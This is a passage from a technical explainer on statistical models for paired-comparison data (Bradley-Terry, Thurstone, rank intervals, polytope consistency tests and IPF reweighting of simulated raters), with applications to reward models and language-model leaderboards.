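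Tsukida and Gupta prefer maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Training a reward model with the usual loss applies the same principle. For the Bradley-Terry model, let w_i be the number of comparisons that item i won, m_ij the number of times raters compared i with j, and π_i = e^(r_i) the strength of item i. The best-fitting strengths satisfy

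$$w_i = \sum_{j \ne i} m_{ij}\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

At the fitted strengths, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number of wins. The equations can be solved by setting every strength to 1, then repeatedly replacing each item's strength with its wins divided by the sum of m_ij/(π_i + π_j) until the strengths settle.

The votes enter these equations only as each item's total wins, so the fit cannot detect circular preferences. Suppose the data include one vote each for A over B, B over C and C over A. Reversing all three would leave every item with the same number of wins and therefore the same score.

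Maximum likelihood can give finite scores to a pair with a unanimous result, as long as other comparisons constrain both scores. But an item that wins every comparison gets an infinite score, as Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. Hamilton and colleagues state that scores are finite if and only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Data from small panels often fail this condition. One remedy is to treat a 10–0 result as 9.5–0.5, which gives odds of 19 to 1. Another is to add a prior distribution that makes extreme scores unlikely.

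### What the scores mean

Thurstone's scores have an arbitrary zero and unit, so an analyst can rescale them to run from 0 to 1 without losing information. Bradley-Terry strengths are on a ratio scale, with a fixed zero and an arbitrary unit. The ratio of two strengths is the odds that the first item beats the second, so doubling every strength leaves the predictions unchanged, but adding 1 to every strength changes them. This is why Cooke warns against rescaling strengths to run from 0 to 1. Reward models use the logarithms of strengths, and adding a constant to these doesn't change the predictions, but stretching them does.

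On either scale, the gap between two items measures how lopsided the vote is compared with the noise, not how strongly raters feel. If every rater slightly prefers A to B, the fitted gap for that pair is infinite, but if three quarters of raters love A and the rest hate it, the Bradley-Terry gap is only 1.1.

The two models make similar predictions. For example, suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply, so two odds of 3 to 1 give 9 to 1, and A should beat C 90% of the time. Under Thurstone's Case V, the gaps between scores add, so two gaps of 0.674 give 1.349, and A should beat C Φ(1.349), or about 91%, of the time. Distinguishing these predictions reliably would take more than 2,000 raters, even if the first two shares were known exactly.

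The models differ more at the extremes because the logistic curve has fatter tails than the normal curve. If each of five items beats the next 75% of the time, Bradley-Terry gives the weakest a 1.2% chance of beating the strongest, while Thurstone gives it about 0.35%. An analyst who cares about rare upsets should not rely on either figure without checking it. For most purposes, though, the choice between the models matters much less than their shared assumption that one score per item is enough.

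### Confidence intervals for scores

For a long time, there was no good method for calculating confidence intervals for Thurstone's scores. *Louis Leon Thurstone in Monte Carlo*, a paper on image-quality experiments, reports that this led some researchers to give up on his analysis. Simulation solves the problem with very little mathematics. UNIBALANCE fits the scores, uses them to simulate a new set of answers from the same number of raters, and fits the model again to those answers. It repeats the simulation and refitting 500 times and reports the middle 90% of the results for each score.

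If 15 of 20 raters prefer A to B, the program simulates 500 panels of 20 raters who each choose A with probability 75%. After it removes the 25 lowest and 25 highest results, A's share of the votes ranges from about 60% to 90%. The program then converts these shares into a range for the gap between the two scores.

Large-sample theory gives a similar answer from a formula. When the chance that A wins is p, each comparison contributes p(1 − p) units of information about the Bradley-Terry gap between A and B. With N raters and a single pair, the estimated gap and its standard error are

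$$\hat{r}_A - \hat{r}_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\,p(1-p)}}$$

For 15 votes out of 20, the gap is 1.10 and its standard error is 0.52. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 0.09 to 2.11, and the logistic curve turns those gaps back into shares of 52% and 89%. The same calculation for larger panels gives

| Raters | Prefer A | 95% interval for the share | Prefer B |
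|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 52–89% | 5 |
| 200 | 150 | 69–81% | 50 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 73–77% | 500 |

The interval shrinks from 37 points to 4 as the panel grows, but a quarter of the raters still prefer B. A narrow interval around a score means the analyst knows the split precisely, whether the split is large or small.

With many items, the analyst also has to account for correlation between the errors in different scores. Cattelan uses a survey of 303 students in Vienna who chose between pairs of six universities for a semester abroad. With Stockholm, the least popular, fixed at zero, the Thurstone scores are 0.98 for London, 0.56 for Paris, 0.33 for both Barcelona and St. Gallen, and 0.24 for Milan. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 0.04 for its comparison with Stockholm. To compare any two universities, Cattelan uses quasi-standard errors, which one can combine as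 if the scores were independent. For St. Gallen and Milan they are 0.030 and 0.031, which combine to √(0.030² + 0.031²) = 0.043. The gap between the two scores is 0.085, or 1.98 times the combined error, and Cattelan concludes that the students preferred St. Gallen (p = 0.02, one-sided).

But when the students compared those two universities directly, 140 chose St. Gallen, 135 chose Milan and 28 had no preference. Almost all the evidence for a difference comes from how each university did against the other four, so the conclusion depends on assuming that each university has a single score that applies in every comparison.

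The test also treats each student's 15 comparisons as if they came from 15 different people. Cattelan warns that answers from one person may well be related, and disagreement makes this worse. Suppose 20 raters each compare a divisive answer with five others, and half of them always choose it while the other half never do. A formula that treats the 100 votes as independent gives a margin of error of 10 percentage points. But the votes contain no more information about the divisive answer than one vote from each rater would, so the real margin is 22 points. Simulating each comparison separately from the fitted model would make the same mistake.

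If the data include rater identifiers, a better method is to resample whole raters with replacement, keeping all of each rater's comparisons, and refit the model to each resampled panel. This works for a fixed list of items with one score each. A neural reward model uses the same weights to score every response, and intervals are much harder to get.

### From uncertain scores to uncertain ranks

People often care more about the order of items than about their scores, especially on leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. Ranks are hard to estimate when scores are close, because a tiny change can swap two items. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution for the scores and updates it with the data, which gives the uncertainty in the ranks directly. Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, give every Bradley-Terry score a normal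 prior centred on zero. Their software draws thousands of sets of scores from the updated distribution and ranks the items within each set. If an item comes first in 700 of 1,000 sets, it has a 70% chance of being the best, given the model and the prior. The prior also keeps scores finite when an item has won every comparison.

Checking whether two items' intervals overlap is a common shortcut that misses some real differences. If two independent scores each have a standard error of 1 and are 3 points apart, their 95% intervals overlap. But the standard error of the difference is 1.41, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 and excludes zero.

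For this reason, *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) builds rank intervals from score differences. The method computes an interval for every relevant difference, making the intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true differences at once 95% of the time. For the 45 differences between ten equally well-measured models, each interval extends about 3.2 standard errors either side instead of 1.96. The method then counts how many models are clearly better and how many are clearly worse than a given one. If two of the other nine are clearly better and three are clearly worse, the model's rank is somewhere from 3 to 7.

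They applied this to about 140,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from language models. Each model's score was a baseline plus an adjustment for each of ten tags on the prompt, such as "code" or "creative writing". For prompts tagged only as problem solving, eight of the ten models had 95% intervals that included first place. For prompts tagged only for specificity, however, Grok-4's interval included only first place, while Qwen-Max's ran from 6th to 10th. A single ranking from 1 to 10 would not have shown that first place was uncertain for the problem-solving prompts but clear for the specificity prompts.

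In a smaller analysis of five models, the intervals widened as prompts got longer. GPT-4-1106 was clearly first for prompts under 240 tokens, but above 1,127 tokens any of the five could have held any rank. Each model's score was fitted as a linear function of prompt length, so the wide intervals reflect how little the data determined the slopes and don't show that the models are equally good at long prompts.

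Rank intervals were also wider for creative prompts than for complex coding prompts, which Avelar Menendez and colleagues attribute to more subjective and varied preferences. The intervals alone can't support that explanation, because they widen when comparisons are few or scores are close together. Scores can be close because raters disagree or because the answers are about equally good. For a given number of votes, a Bradley-Terry score gap is estimated most precisely when the votes split evenly, since p(1 − p) is largest at 50%. With enough votes, every model whose score differed from the rest would get a single rank, even if people still disagreed as much as before.

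Uncertainty about the order can also guide which comparison to collect next. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, rank summaries and stories with a language model as the rater. After each round they approximate the uncertainty in the scores with a normal distribution and calculate the chance that each pair is in the wrong order:

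$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|\hat{r}_i - \hat{r}_j|}{\text{standard error of the difference}}\right)$$

They then ask the judge about the pair with the highest chance. This roughly halved the number of comparisons needed, a large saving for a collection like their 1,056 stories, with more than half a million pairs. The method works because most pairs in a long list are so far apart that asking about them adds little information.

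Sometimes a ranking with ties is more useful than a strict order with wide intervals. *Bayesian Rank-Clustering* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2025) uses a prior that allows groups of items to have exactly the same Bradley-Terry strength. Its algorithm repeatedly proposes splitting a group or merging two neighbouring ones, and accepts or rejects each proposal according to how well the result fits the data and the prior. From 1,230 basketball games between 30 teams, it found six to nine groups (an 80% interval), with four teams apparently tied for first place and six for last. Pearce and Erosheva chose a prior for this analysis that encourages ties. In simulations, the method almost never merged items that really differed, but neighbouring groups differed by odds of 4 to 1, and smaller differences would be harder to detect.

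Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models leave out differences between raters by design, which makes ties hard to interpret when the items are matters of taste. When 280 people from northern Japan ranked ten kinds of sushi, tuna and shrimp tied for second place behind fatty tuna. The tie means only that the model predicts an even split between tuna and shrimp, which could come from indifference or from two groups with opposite preferences.

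## Testing whether consistent raters could have produced the data

The tie between tuna and shrimp would be easier to interpret if the analyst knew how many people held each ranking of the sushi, but pair shares often don't determine this. Here, a consistent rater has a utility for every item, with no two equal, and always chooses the item with the higher utility. Some sets of pair shares could not have come from any population of consistent raters, and most of the others could have come from many different populations. Only the order of the utilities affects a consistent rater's choices, so an analyst can look for a distribution over rankings (a fraction of raters for each possible ranking) that reproduces every pair share.

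### Marschak's condition for three items

Marschak found the exact condition for three items. Neslo gives it as

$$1 \le p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) \le 2$$

The condition is necessary because a consistent rater must agree with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Agreeing with all three would make the rater's preferences circular, and so would rejecting all three. The shares of raters who agree with each statement add up to the average number of agreements per rater, so their sum must lie between 1 and 2.

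The condition is also sufficient. The three shares are the coordinates of a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. The condition cuts off two opposite corners of the cube, (0,0,0) and (1,1,1), along parallel planes. At least three faces meet at any corner of the remaining solid, and at most one of them lies on a cutting plane, so at least two coordinates must be 0 or 1. The third must be 0 or 1 as well, since otherwise the sum could not be exactly 1 or 2. So the solid's only corners are the cube's other six corners, and each matches one ranking. For example, (1,1,0) is A over B over C, and (0,0,1) is the reverse. Every point in the solid is a weighted average of these corners, so raters split among the rankings in proportion to the weights would produce the three shares.

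The condition is fairly permissive, because the solid fills two thirds of the cube. It is stricter when two of the shares are lopsided. If 90% prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, at least 80% must prefer A to C.

If raters can declare ties, let p(i,j) be the share who value i at least as highly as j. A rater who is indifferent between all three items agrees with all three statements, which restores the corner (1,1,1) and raises the upper limit to 3. Neslo proves that this relaxed condition is sufficient by matching only the sum of the three shares, whereas the cube argument matches each share separately. No share can exceed 1, so the new upper limit excludes nothing and only the lower limit still matters. It must hold in both directions around the circle.

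Forced choices hide indifference but can still satisfy the original condition. Raters who toss a coin for every pair produce shares of 50% and a sum of 1.5, the same as if all six rankings were equally common. They pass the test, so it can't replace the earlier checks on individual raters.

### The stricter condition for Bradley-Terry

Because odds multiply under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds around any circle, from A to B to C and back to A, must multiply to 1. The product of the shares must therefore be the same in both directions:

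$$p(A,B)\,p(B,C)\,p(C,A) = p(B,A)\,p(C,B)\,p(A,C)$$

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) write this condition in logarithms, requiring the log-odds around the circle to add up to zero. Bradley-Terry scores exist if raters compare every pair, all shares lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the condition holds for every three items. One item's score can then be set to zero, and every other item's score is its log-odds of beating that one.

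If 75% of consistent raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, Marschak's condition allows the share who prefer A to C to be anywhere from 50% to 100%, while Bradley-Terry requires exactly 90%. Any shares that satisfy Bradley-Terry also satisfy Marschak's condition, because Bradley-Terry shares can be produced by drawing a noisy value for each item and ranking the items by those values.

The table compares the two models on four sets of shares. The Bradley-Terry predictions assume equal numbers of votes on each pair.

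| A over B, B over C, C over A | Sum | Populations of consistent raters | Bradley-Terry predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75%, 25% | 1.75 | Many | 68%, 68%, 18% |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2 | Exactly one | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 2.4 | None | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.5 | Many | 50%, 50%, 50% |

Suppose 75% of raters prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 25% prefer C to A. One population that fits has three quarters of raters ranking A over B over C and the rest ranking them in reverse. Each rater is consistent, and the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Bradley-Terry still fails because A beats C by the same margin as it beats B, although C ranks below B. The model requires the product of the three rates to be the same in both directions around the triple, but here the products are 0.14 and 0.05.

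When all three proportions are 2/3, as with Cooke's composers, they sum to exactly 2, so every rater must agree with two of the three statements. Only three rankings allow this, and a third of the raters must hold each one.

Some models that are more flexible than Bradley-Terry can't represent these three camps either. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) shows that a majority cycle is impossible if every item's noise is independent and has the same distribution. Giving each item its own noise distribution allows weak cycles, but the paper cites a 1965 result that, with three independent utilities, the smallest share in the cycle can't exceed about 61.8%. Shares of 2/3 therefore require utilities that are correlated across items, so a model that gives each answer its own independent spread can't represent the three camps.

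Such cycles seem to be rare. In seven election datasets, Makhijani and Ugander's counts add up to 29 majority cycles among 1,757 sets of three candidates. A more common problem is probably shares like 75%, 75% and 25%, which violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle.

No population of consistent raters can produce shares of 80% for all three statements. A rater with circular preferences can agree with all three, but a consistent rater can agree with at most two. The shares sum to 2.4, so at least 40% of raters must have circular preferences. If the shares instead count raters who find one item at least as good as the other, consistent raters can produce them, but only if at least 40% are indifferent between all three items. Bradley-Terry gives the three items equal scores both in this case and for the three camps, so the scores can't be used to tell which pattern is impossible.

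**50% three times.** Bradley-Terry fits these shares perfectly, but very different populations could have produced them, as explained below.

A majority cycle is a poor sign of inconsistent raters. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a professor who always picks the nearest of three meeting places but teaches in a different building on each of three days. She is consistent each day, but her choices across the three days form the 2/3 cycle. A colleague chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His majority preferences contain no cycle, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2, so no mixture of rankings can explain his choices. The professor's case also shows that a "population" of rankings may describe one person whose preferences change, so passing the test doesn't prove that raters disagree.

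Regenwetter and colleagues also warn against judging a group by its number of circular answers. If raters answer three pairs by tossing a coin, about 25% of them give circular answers, half in each direction, and the group passes the test. If instead 10% of raters give circular answers, all in the same direction, and the rest form the three equal camps, each share is 70% and the group fails.

### More than three items

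With four or five items, an analyst only needs to check Marschak's condition on every set of three. Regenwetter and colleagues count 20 inequalities for five items, two for each of the ten sets. With six or more items, shares can pass all these checks even when no group of consistent raters could have produced them.

Suppose there are three pairs of answers, A and a, B and b, C and c. Everyone prefers each capital-letter answer to the lower-case answers from the other two pairs, so A beats b and c. Raters split evenly on every other comparison, including A against a. Marschak's condition holds for every three answers. But a rater who prefers a to A and b to B would have circular preferences, with a over A, A over b, b over B and B over a. A consistent rater can therefore prefer the lower-case answer in at most one of the three pairs. If every rater were consistent, the shares preferring the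 lower-case answer in each pair would add up to at most 100%, but here they add up to 150%.

In general, each ranking can be written as a point with one coordinate per pair, equal to 1 if the ranking puts the first item above the second and 0 otherwise. Consistent raters could have produced a set of pair shares only if it is a weighted average of these points. All such averages form a many-sided solid called the linear ordering polytope, which for three items is a cube with two corners sliced off. Nobody has a complete list of its faces for larger numbers of items. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports doubts that a manageable list exists. *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022) describes one as apparently out of reach because a related problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.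 Allowing ties doesn't make the problem easier, and *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) leaves both versions unsolved.

An analyst can still test a set of shares without knowing the faces. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016) presents a statistical test that works from the corners, which are the rankings themselves. The test finds the mixture of rankings whose shares are closest to the observed ones and uses the distance between the two sets of shares to measure the misfit. If all three observed shares are 80%, the closest possible shares are all 2/3, about 13 percentage points lower on each pair.

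Listing all the rankings soon becomes impractical, since storing every ranking of 13 items takes about 61 gigabytes (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026, *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*). A common alternative starts with a few rankings, finds their best mixture, adds the ranking that would most improve the fit, and repeats until no ranking helps. The search for the next ranking is the slow step. Chang and colleagues treat each ranking as a path from the empty set to the full set, adding one item at a time, and use a shortest-path algorithm to find the best one. With 25 items, there are about 34 million sets, compared with more than 10²⁵ rankings, and their algorithms cut the time for one test from 57 hours to 25 minutes. The method handles up to 35 items on a desktop computer, more than the 26 food products in Neslo's study.

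### Sampling error and results on real data

Shares from a finite panel can fall outside the polytope by chance. If a different group of 100 raters judges each of three pairs and every share is 70%, the sum of 2.1 is only 1.3 standard errors above the limit of 2. With shares of 80%, it is almost six standard errors above. If the same raters judge all three pairs, each consistent rater contributes 1 or 2 to the sum, so the observed shares can fall outside the polytope only if at least one rater gave circular answers. The test is therefore most useful when different raters judged different pairs.

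The usual chi-squared test gives the wrong p-value because, when the observed shares lie outside the polytope, the best-fitting shares lie on its boundary. Regenwetter and colleagues instead use a mixture of chi-squared distributions, with weights that depend on the shape of the polytope near the best fit. They applied this test to 107 datasets of people's choices, many from studies designed to provoke inconsistent preferences. Twelve fell outside the polytope, but only four did so significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

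That is encouraging for anyone who wants to recover a distribution, but it isn't strong evidence that people are consistent. Most of the studies they reviewed used five items or fewer, and some let people change earlier answers, which breaks the test's assumption of independent choices. More items can make violations easier to detect. When Chang and colleagues compared a 25-item dataset with random subsets about half that size, the full dataset gave stronger evidence against a population of rankings than at least three quarters of the subsets.

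Chang and colleagues also tested choices by two language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. No mixture of rankings could explain either model's choices, and GPT-6 Luna's were significantly further from the polytope. Developers who use language models as raters therefore shouldn't assume that the answers come from a population of consistent judges.

### When a reward model has true scores to find

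Most preference datasets for language models have only two answers per prompt, and preferences between two answers can't form a circle. Consistent raters could produce any share of votes for one answer, and Bradley-Terry can fit any share except 0% and 100%. A developer can test either model directly only if raters compare at least three answers to the same prompt.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry scores exist whenever the winning and losing answers are drawn independently of each other, given the prompt. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. A developer can meet the independence condition by having a good generator write every winner and a bad generator write every loser, but the scores then describe the two generators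 rather than the preferences of any group of raters.

If no scores fit exactly, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true shares, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The scores therefore depend on which pairs the developer collects. In the example with 75%, 75% and 25%, the true share who prefer A to C is 75%, but the model predicts 82% if each pair gets the same number of votes and 90% if nobody compares A with C.

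A conflict can also go undetected when a network treats different answers as the same. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into a part from this failure and a part from circles of preferences that no single score can fit. More detailed features reduce the first part but can expose more circles. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. However, a network with more detailed features can always reproduce the coarser network's scores, so more detail shouldn't raise the total with unlimited data and perfect fitting. The intermediate optimum therefore probably reflects limits in the data or the training.

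### Many populations behind the same shares

Even when consistent raters could have produced the shares, the shares rarely determine what fraction of raters holds each ranking. Three items have six possible rankings, whose fractions must add up to 1, so an analyst has to find five numbers from three shares. With five items, the analyst has to find 119 numbers from ten shares.

In the earlier example, half the raters ranked A over B over C and half ranked them in reverse, so the shares were 50% for every pair although B was nobody's favourite. The shares are also 50% if all six rankings are equally common, but then B is the favourite of a third of raters. More generally, the shares are 50% whenever each ranking is exactly as common as its reverse, and B could then be the favourite of anywhere from none to half of the raters.

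Perfectly even splits are not the only problem. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example in which two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C and two thirds prefer B to C. Two populations that fit are

| Ranking | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B over A over C | 1/3 | 0 |
| C over A over B | 1/3 | 0 |
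| C over B over A | 0 | 1/3 |

In population 1, equal shares of raters rank each answer first, while in population 2 two thirds rank A first and none rank B first. No analysis of the pair shares can distinguish the two populations, however many votes it uses.

The shares do limit what fraction of raters can rank an item first. Kim and colleagues prove that this fraction can't exceed the item's lowest share against any other item, because raters who rank it first prefer it in every comparison. In the example, A can be the favourite of at most two thirds of raters, and B and C of at most a third each, so A must be the favourite of at least a third. For three items, these limits describe the possible first-place shares exactly, but for more items they can allow some that no population of rankings could produce.

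The limits can also be loose. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, the upper limits on first-place shares averaged 19%, nearly four times the actual average share, which must be 5% with 20 films. Kim and colleagues nevertheless call them "meaningfully tight". The limits are most informative about items that lose heavily to at least one other. For example, if 95% of raters prefer one film to another, at most 5% can have the second as their favourite.

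More information about each rater narrows the possibilities much further. When all shares are 50%, an analyst could take the raters who prefer A to B and ask them to choose between B and C. All of them would choose B if the population were two opposed camps, but only a third would if all six rankings were equally common. Repeating the question about A and B, as Saravanan and colleagues recommend doing with comparisons, wouldn't distinguish the two populations, because raters in both would give the same answer as before.

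An analyst who has only the pair shares must add an assumption to choose between the populations that fit them. Iterative proportional fitting (IPF), for instance, chooses the population closest to its starting sample of simulated raters, so anything the shares don't determine depends on that sample.

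## Recovering a distribution of utilities by reweighting simulated raters

An analyst can simulate many raters with random utilities, then weight them so that their vote shares on each pair match the real panel's. The weighted raters give an estimate of how utilities vary across the panel. Unlike a Thurstone or Bradley-Terry fit, this method can reproduce any set of vote shares that consistent raters could have produced, as long as there are enough simulated raters. However, a good deal of the estimate comes from the distribution used to draw the simulated utilities rather than from the panel's votes.

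### Running a model backwards

Anyone who knew a rater's utilities could work out all of that rater's choices. Call this calculation G. It takes a list of utilities and returns a list of answers. The analyst has the opposite problem of knowing the answers and wanting the utilities. Neslo and Cooke define the solution with two random vectors, X for the utilities of a randomly chosen rater and Y for the observed answers. X is a probabilistic inverse of G at Y if

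$$G(X) \sim Y$$

where ∼ means "has the same distribution as". In words, if the analyst draws raters from X and computes their choices, each answer turns up as often as it did in the data. Often the data fix only some features of Y, such as the pair shares, and then any X that reproduces those features will do.

Risk analysts developed probabilistic inversion for physical models. *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion* (Du, Kurowicka and Cooke, 2006) gives the example of a plume of gas whose width at distance x is Ax^B. Nobody can observe A and B, so experts can't sensibly judge them, but they can judge how wide the plume will be after 500 metres and after a kilometre. Probabilistic inversion finds a distribution for A and B that reproduces those judgements. A and B were independent in the starting sample but had a strong negative correlation in the solution. Reweighting can also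 produce correlations between utilities that the starting sample lacked, so the analyst doesn't have to assume how utilities are correlated, as Thurstone did.

### Putting every rater on one scale

The zero and unit of each rater's utilities are arbitrary, so the analyst needs a common scale before simulating raters. Cooke assumes that every rater prefers a "very very good" outcome to a "very very bad" one and places all the items between them. The bad outcome gets a utility of 0 and the good one 1, so every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1. The two outcomes don't have to be among the items.

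Cooke calls this assumption "very mild", and it is, as a claim about what people prefer. For chatbot answers, the two outcomes could be a perfect answer and an insulting piece of nonsense. But the assumption doesn't mean that two raters who both give an answer 0.6 value it equally. Suppose one rater gives A 0.8 and B 0.4, and another gives A 0.3 and B 0.6. A then averages 0.55 and B 0.50. Now suppose we replace the good outcome with a better one that the first rater values twice as much and the second values no more than before. The first rater's utilities halve to 0.4 and 0.2, so A averages 0.35 and B 0.40. B now leads, although neither rater has changed their mind. We can't tell from choices between the items which pair of reference outcomes is right.

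### Two ways to reweight

The analyst usually starts by drawing each simulated rater's utility for every item independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The analyst then computes each rater's choices and gives every rater the same starting weight.

Reweighting is simple when there is only one pair share to match. *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses* (Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with 10,000 simulated raters and two items. About half of the raters prefer the first item, but the target share is 80%. Each rater who prefers the first item therefore gets a weight of 0.8/5,000, or 0.00016, and each of the others gets 0.2/5,000, or 0.00004.

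With several questions, a change that fixes one share usually disturbs another. IPF deals with this by going through the questions in turn, again and again. Let w be a simulated rater's weight. For question m, let t_m be the target share for the answer this rater gives, and s_m the share that answer has under the current weights. The update is

$$w \leftarrow w \times \frac{t_m}{s_m}$$

If 60% of the panel gave an answer and the simulated raters who give it have 40% of the total weight, each of their weights rises by half. The Dutch engineer Jan Kruithof published this procedure in 1937 for calculating telephone traffic, and the statisticians Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan rediscovered it in 1940.

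PARFUM, which Cooke introduced, computes the same ratio for all M questions from the same weights and multiplies by the average:

$$w \leftarrow w \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{t_m}{s_m}$$

A question can be a paired comparison, a choice of the best of three, or a place in a ranking. The rules require only the simulated answers, so solving G for the utilities is unnecessary.

### Ten simulated raters

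Neslo and Cooke show the procedure on four items and ten simulated raters. In their invented data, 50% of a panel chose A as the best of A, B and C, 30% chose B and 20% chose C. Asked for the best of B, C and D, 25% chose B, 50% chose C and 25% chose D. The table gives each simulated rater's utilities, the answers they imply, and the weights after IPF adjusts for the first question and after it finishes. Every weight starts at 0.1.

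| Rater | A | B | C | D | Best of A, B, C | Best of B, C, D | Weight after first question | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.40 | C | C | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.89 | C | D | 0.04 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.36 | C | C | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.85 | B | D | 0.10 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.25 | B | B | 0.10 | 0.053 |
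| 6 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.28 | C | C | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.36 | C | C | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.32 | A | B | 0.25 | 0.145 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.03 | A | C | 0.25 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.60 | B | B | 0.10 | 0.053 |

At the start, two of the ten raters choose A in the first question, three choose B and five choose C. To reach the target shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, IPF multiplies the weights of those who choose A by 2.5, leaves the weights of those who choose B unchanged and multiplies the weights of those who choose C by 0.4. In the second question, the raters who choose C now have 41% of the weight instead of the target 50%, so IPF multiplies their weights by 0.5/0.41, which raises rater 9's weight from 0.25 to 0.305. Adjusting for the second question lowers A's share in the first to 44%, so IPF repeats both adjustments.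 After 17 rounds, both sets of shares match their targets to seven decimal places. PARFUM needs 75 rounds and ends with weights that differ from IPF's by at most 0.0003.

IPF gives rater 9 more than a third of the total weight, and any other weighting that fits the panel's answers must give it at least 0.30. Half the panel chose C over B and D, but only 20% chose C over A and B. So at least 30% of the panel must have chosen C over B and D but not over A and B. If these people are consistent, they prefer C to B, so they must have chosen A when the options were A, B and C. Rater 9 is the only one of the ten simulated raters who answers both questions that way.

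The effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, is a common measure of how many raters effectively contribute. Here it is 5.0 out of 10. Neslo and Cooke use ten raters only as a demonstration and warn that real applications need far more.

| Item | Mean, ten raters | Standard deviation, ten raters | Mean, very large sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
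| C | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

The last column gives the means that IPF would reach with a very large uniform sample and the same targets. C rises from last place to second. It came last with ten raters because rater 9 happens to have low utilities for everything, including 0.13 for C. A sample of 10,000 raters would have an effective size of about 5,700, a similar fraction to that of the ten-rater sample, but no single rater would have more than 0.04% of the weight.

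The correlations from the ten raters are no more reliable. The samples and weights give a correlation of 0.53 between A and B and −0.33 between A and D, but Neslo and Cooke print 0.78 and 0.23. They admit that their table isn't a valid correlation matrix, and they blame rounding and the small sample. But there is probably a mistake in the calculation, because correlations calculated correctly from weighted samples always form a valid matrix, apart from tiny rounding errors.

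### When the reweighting settles down

The mathematician Imre Csiszár proved in 1975 that IPF converges whenever some weighting of the simulated raters meets all the targets. Csiszár gives a short version of the proof in *Iterative Algorithms with an Information Geometry Background*, a set of lecture slides. It measures how far one set of weights, q, is from another, w, by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

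$$D(q \,\|\, w) = \sum_l q_l \log\frac{q_l}{w_l}$$

This is zero when the two sets are the same and positive otherwise. Let q be any weights that meet every target, and suppose one IPF update changes the weights from w to w′. Then

$$D(q \,\|\, w) = D(q \,\|\, w') + D(w' \,\|\, w)$$

Every update therefore brings the weights closer to every solution by an amount equal to the size of the update. The distance to a solution is finite at the start and can't fall below zero, so the updates must shrink towards zero, and the weights settle at a point that meets all the targets. Adding up the equation over all the updates shows that their sizes have the same total whichever solution q we choose. That total equals the distance from the start to IPF's own answer, and every other solution is further from the start. Dykstra (1985) notes in *An Iterative Procedure for Obtaining I-Projections onto the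 Intersection of Convex Sets* that Csiszár's theorem requires a finite set of possibilities, and a sample of simulated raters is always finite.

If no weighting meets all the targets, IPF does not converge. Each update meets the latest target but violates an earlier one, and *Integrating inconsistent data in a probabilistic model* (2004) reports that the procedure tends to cycle. The result then depends on when the analyst stops.

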